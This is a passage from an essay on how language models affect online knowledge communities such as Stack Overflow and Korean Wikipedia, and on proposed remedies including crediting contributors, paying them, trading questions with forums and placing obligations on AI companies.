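Repeated questions are useful too, because many people first join a forum by asking one. About 30 per cent of the people whose questions Wachs and colleagues followed on Stack Overflow had never posted before. A forum that no longer attracts beginners may have fewer experts some years later.

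Post counts can also understate what a site has lost. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) searched 3.8 million answers on 170 sister sites of Stack Overflow for 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore". By the second quarter of 2023, their use was about 14 per cent above its earlier trend. Relative to ordinary words, it rose by about 29 per cent on the third of sites where people had edited their answers least, and didn't rise on the most edited third. The least edited sites also lost the most answers, and the monthly number roughly halved on the typical one. If chatbots wrote some of the remaining answers, these sites lost more human experience than the count suggests. However, Liu couldn't observe who used a chatbot, and people may also have picked up the vocabulary by reading.

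### More articles from a few editors

A language model can also help volunteers produce more, as it has on Korean Wikipedia. One of its editors told Song and colleagues that the Korean edition has about a tenth as many articles as the English one, but only 2.5 per cent as many active contributors. In spring 2025 the Korean edition gained WikiVault, a tool that a community member built with support from Wikimedia Korea. An editor picks an English article, and WikiVault produces a Korean draft with links and citations for the editor to check.

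Only 55 people, about one in 900 editors, used WikiVault in its first ten months. They used it to create 11 per cent of the new articles and add 27 per cent of the new text. Nearly 80 per cent of them had made more than 1,000 edits before they tried it, so the tool mainly increased the output of people who were already committed.

Almost all of this work was translation. A translated article adds no new facts, but it makes existing ones available to Koreans who don't read English. The tool was much less useful for subjects that English Wikipedia doesn't cover. When one editor used it to draft an article on a Korean stew, it relied on blogs and columns that Wikipedia doesn't accept as sources, and the editor had to start the research again. Another editor travelled to two historic towns to take photographs and collect local material, which no model could have done.

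Translated articles also carried over the English edition's choices about what to include and how to describe it. English articles may call an athlete one of the world's best if a source says so, but a Korean editor considered this a breach of neutrality. The same editor noticed more people treating English Wikipedia's style as correct. In response, members organised an event to write about local subjects.

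Checking the translations then became the bottleneck. One editor counted 3,366 waiting for review, and in February 2026 the community limited each person's daily use of the tool. The limit makes sense if an unchecked article can do readers more harm than a missing one.

New Wikipedia editors may benefit less from language models than experienced ones. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models for their edits. Experienced editors knew how to fit the output to Wikipedia's rules. Beginners had to judge generated text before they had learned how, and other editors often rejected their work. They also missed out on the small tasks that earlier beginners had learned from. One new Korean editor had a better experience and thought he might have dropped out without WikiVault, but he also had a mentor, who had recommended it.

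### What one upvote can do

People who write for free still respond when others notice their work. Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, Wachs and colleagues gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow. They then compared the people who asked them with people who received no extra vote, 22,856 people in all.

Within four weeks, 18.4 per cent of those with an extra vote had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3 per cent of the comparison group. They were also slightly more likely to ask another question (28.8 against 27.1 per cent). A second upvote had no additional effect. After twelve weeks the effect on asking had faded, but the effect on answering remained. More people in the comparison group had deleted their questions and dropped out of the data, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for this.

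That means about 21 more people helped a stranger for every 1,000 who received an upvote, a worthwhile effect for so little effort. Besides flattering the asker, an upvote moves the question up the site's rankings, so someone is more likely to answer it, and receiving an answer seems to explain a substantial part of the later willingness to help. Credit in a chatbot's reply wouldn't lead to that exchange between two people.

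Credit might still encourage people to publish. An AI company could tell the tuner that its chatbot had used her post to help 40 people last month. It is an open question whether such a message would keep her writing, but symbolic awards have increased the retention of Wikipedia editors by about a fifth, according to research that Wachs and colleagues cite.

Credit of this kind works only for retrieval, so it leaves out anyone whose writing influenced a model only through training. A link to Wikipedia credits the site rather than the volunteer who corrected the sentence. Credit also doesn't replace lost visits for an author who depends on advertising income.

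### Who would get the money?

Some large publishers already sell licences to AI developers, Google reportedly pays some publishers it has invited, and the Wikimedia Foundation charges big companies for its data feed. Cloudflare and other network providers also want AI companies to pay for crawling. Tech Policy Press' *Abundance vs Scarcity* objects that this would compensate publishers "with sufficient scale and bargaining power".

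The tuner has neither. If crawlers fetched her post 1,000 times a month at a tenth of a cent per fetch, she would earn a dollar. More likely, they would skip her page and use one of the 999 others that explain the same repair. Developers pay for what they can't easily get elsewhere, so payment suits a medical publisher or a large news archive far better than a typical blog.

Even when money reaches a shared project, it may not reach the people who wrote the text. Noroozian and colleagues point out that nobody owns the knowledge commons as a whole, so there is no obvious person to pay. The fees Wikimedia receives help run the servers, which benefits every editor and reader, but they don't give anyone a new reason to edit. Paying volunteers directly could make them less willing to contribute. Wachs and colleagues cite experiments in which money displaced people's own wish to do so. Fono and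 colleagues worry that forum members will leave if they see others profit from their unpaid answers.

*When Fair Use Fails* (FAI, 2025), from an American think tank, proposes a narrower scheme. Licensing would apply only if the text was demonstrably valuable for training and its producer was likely to withhold it without payment, among other conditions. Payments would go where they might change what people publish. But the scheme would leave out everyone who would publish anyway, including most Wikipedia editors and perhaps the tuner, and it would give publishers a reason to threaten to withhold their work. It would also be hard to prove that a particular text is valuable for training.

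Licences can also shut out people who had free access before. Macpherson and Tumadóttir object to exclusive contracts, in which one AI company pays for material that its rivals then can't use. A newspaper may need the income, but a university researcher with no budget for a licence loses access to the archive.

### When payment costs a creator her customers

Payment can have a less obvious cost. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform that sells two creators' work alongside its own generated work, much as some stock picture sites do. They assume that:

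- Each buyer takes at most one picture, and a creator's picture is worth less to a buyer the further its style is from her taste.
- A generator trained on both creators' work can match any taste exactly. In the case below, its quality is halfway between theirs.
- The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for generated ones. It gives creators 30 per cent of the revenue from their own sales.
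- A creator who can't cover her costs leaves, and the generator loses the benefit of her work.

The platform keeps all the revenue from generated pictures when there is no compensation, but with compensation the two creators split 30 per cent of that revenue equally if they contribute their work.

Suppose there are 1,000 buyers. A picture that exactly matches a buyer's taste is worth $70 to that buyer if the stronger creator made it and $40 if the weaker creator did. A generated picture is worth $55 to every buyer. The weaker creator needs $516 to cover her costs. These values come from one of the paper's examples, converted to dollars, and its formulas give the following results.

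| | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $35 | $62.50 |
| Price of a generated picture | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 349 | 75 |
| Generated pictures sold | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger creator's income | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Platform's income | $42,892 | $38,894 |

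If the weaker creator earns nothing from the generator, the platform has to leave her enough customers to earn $516, or it will lose her work for training. It therefore keeps creators' pictures cheap, and buyers whose taste is close to hers choose them. Once she earns money from the generator, the platform no longer needs to protect her sales, so it raises the price of creators' pictures to $62.50. That is more than anybody would pay for hers, and most buyers switch to a generated picture at $55.

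She ends up with about fifteen times the income but no customers. Compensation has succeeded if it is meant to support creators, but it has made things worse if it is meant to preserve a public for their work, even though the generator is no better or cheaper than before. The total value buyers get beyond what they pay also falls, from about $6,200 to $280. The platform earns less in this example, so it would compensate creators only if the law required it. If creators had higher costs, the platform could prefer to compensate them.

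This result looks very different from Keinan and Ben-Porat's, in which sharing cost the creators about half their income. That calculation held total revenue fixed, so the creators lost whatever the platform gained. In Luo and colleagues' example, 450 of the 1,000 buyers bought nothing before the generator existed, and the generator brings in enough new revenue to leave both creators better off. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether AI mostly creates new sales or mostly shifts existing ones, and it did both on the stock image platform Goldberg studied.

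The payments are large only because two creators share them. If 1,000 contributors shared the same 30 per cent of revenue, about $15,260, each would get about $15, far less than the weaker creator's costs. Luo and colleagues also find that the weaker creator regains some customers if the generator takes enough effort to use. If the platform pays according to how much each creator's work improves the generator, those who add little may not earn enough to stay.

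A platform can't raise the price of a free blog post. Still, an AI company that depends on authors' future work has some reason to keep sending them readers, and paying them would weaken that reason. The tuner might welcome payment in place of readers if she wants income, but not if she wants to be read.

### Trading questions instead of money

Fono and colleagues propose that developers and forums cooperate without payment. A developer would collect questions that its model answered badly and offer some of them to a forum. The forum would publish those that suited its members, who would answer them in public. The forum would gain activity and the developer would get expert answers to learn from.

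Developers and forums want different questions. A developer learns most from a question its model handles poorly, such as one about a fault in an obscure make of piano, but few forum members may care about it. Fono and colleagues define the ideal selection as the one that maximizes the developer's benefit multiplied by the forum's. If one question is worth 9 to the developer and 1 to the forum, and another is worth 4 to each, the second is better because its product is 16 rather than 9, although the first has the higher sum. Finding this selection would require both sides to disclose everything, and a developer won't want to publish a full list of its model's weaknesses.

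In a simulation with real questions from Stack Exchange and three open models, the developer had to learn from the forum's choices which questions the forum would accept. The developer obtained 51 to 63 per cent of the benefit it was estimated to get under full disclosure, and the forum 58 to 70 per cent. These percentages don't show how much better off either side would be than it is today. The simulation measured the developer's benefit by how unpredictable a question's text was to its model, and the forum's by how often people had viewed the question. It didn't test whether volunteers would write answers for a company that sells them on.

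Unlike the payments in Luo and colleagues' model, this scheme gives contributors no income, but it gives them people to help and keeps the answers public. That makes it a better remedy for the paradox of reuse, though it does little for the tuner if she writes a blog and never visits a forum.

### Obligations to the commons

A third kind of remedy would make AI companies support the commons without paying each author individually. In September 2026 Creative Commons published *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift*, which asks for some say for people who share their work, protection for uses in the public interest, and reciprocity from those who benefit. Creative Commons is still developing and testing CC Signals, a project meant to achieve this. It wants a middle course between unrestricted use and closing the web.

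Macpherson and Tumadóttir, whose new exchange has similar aims, warn that AI companies treat shared knowledge as free raw material and lock up what they collect, while publishers respond by restricting access. Werdmuller (2026), in *To protect the web, we need to renegotiate its value*, explains that the two regard training as fair use and want to protect crawling by researchers and journalists. They also want to change the economics of the web so that publishers have less reason to close their sites. Werdmuller supports the aim but says nobody has a concrete answer yet for what this means in practice.

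Their position on fair use makes the problem harder. If a company may train on a page without permission, the page's author can't require something back in exchange for permission. But requiring permission for everything would favour companies that can afford thousands of contracts. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *The Sharing Shift* puts more weight on enforcement, combining new licences and standards with lawsuits. Without enforcement, a company that contributes nothing gets the same text as one that pays, which is another free rider problem.

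Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, rejects a new bargain because he thinks there was never one to begin with. He thinks most people who share things online are "just talking to each other", and that formal terms would help institutions but burden everyone else with legal language. He adds, commenting on Creative Commons' principles, that sharing isn't a transaction.

He is right that many people never wrote expecting anything in return. But they can still lose interest when nobody replies, and the upvote experiment suggests that even a small response makes people more likely to take part. His objection is stronger against schemes that require each author to choose and state terms. The tuner shouldn't have to study a set of signals before she explains a sticking key. A charge on companies that crawl heavily would require nothing from her, and it could help pay for the servers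 and staff of Wikipedia or a university archive. It wouldn't bring readers back to her blog, and somebody would have to decide which projects deserved the money.
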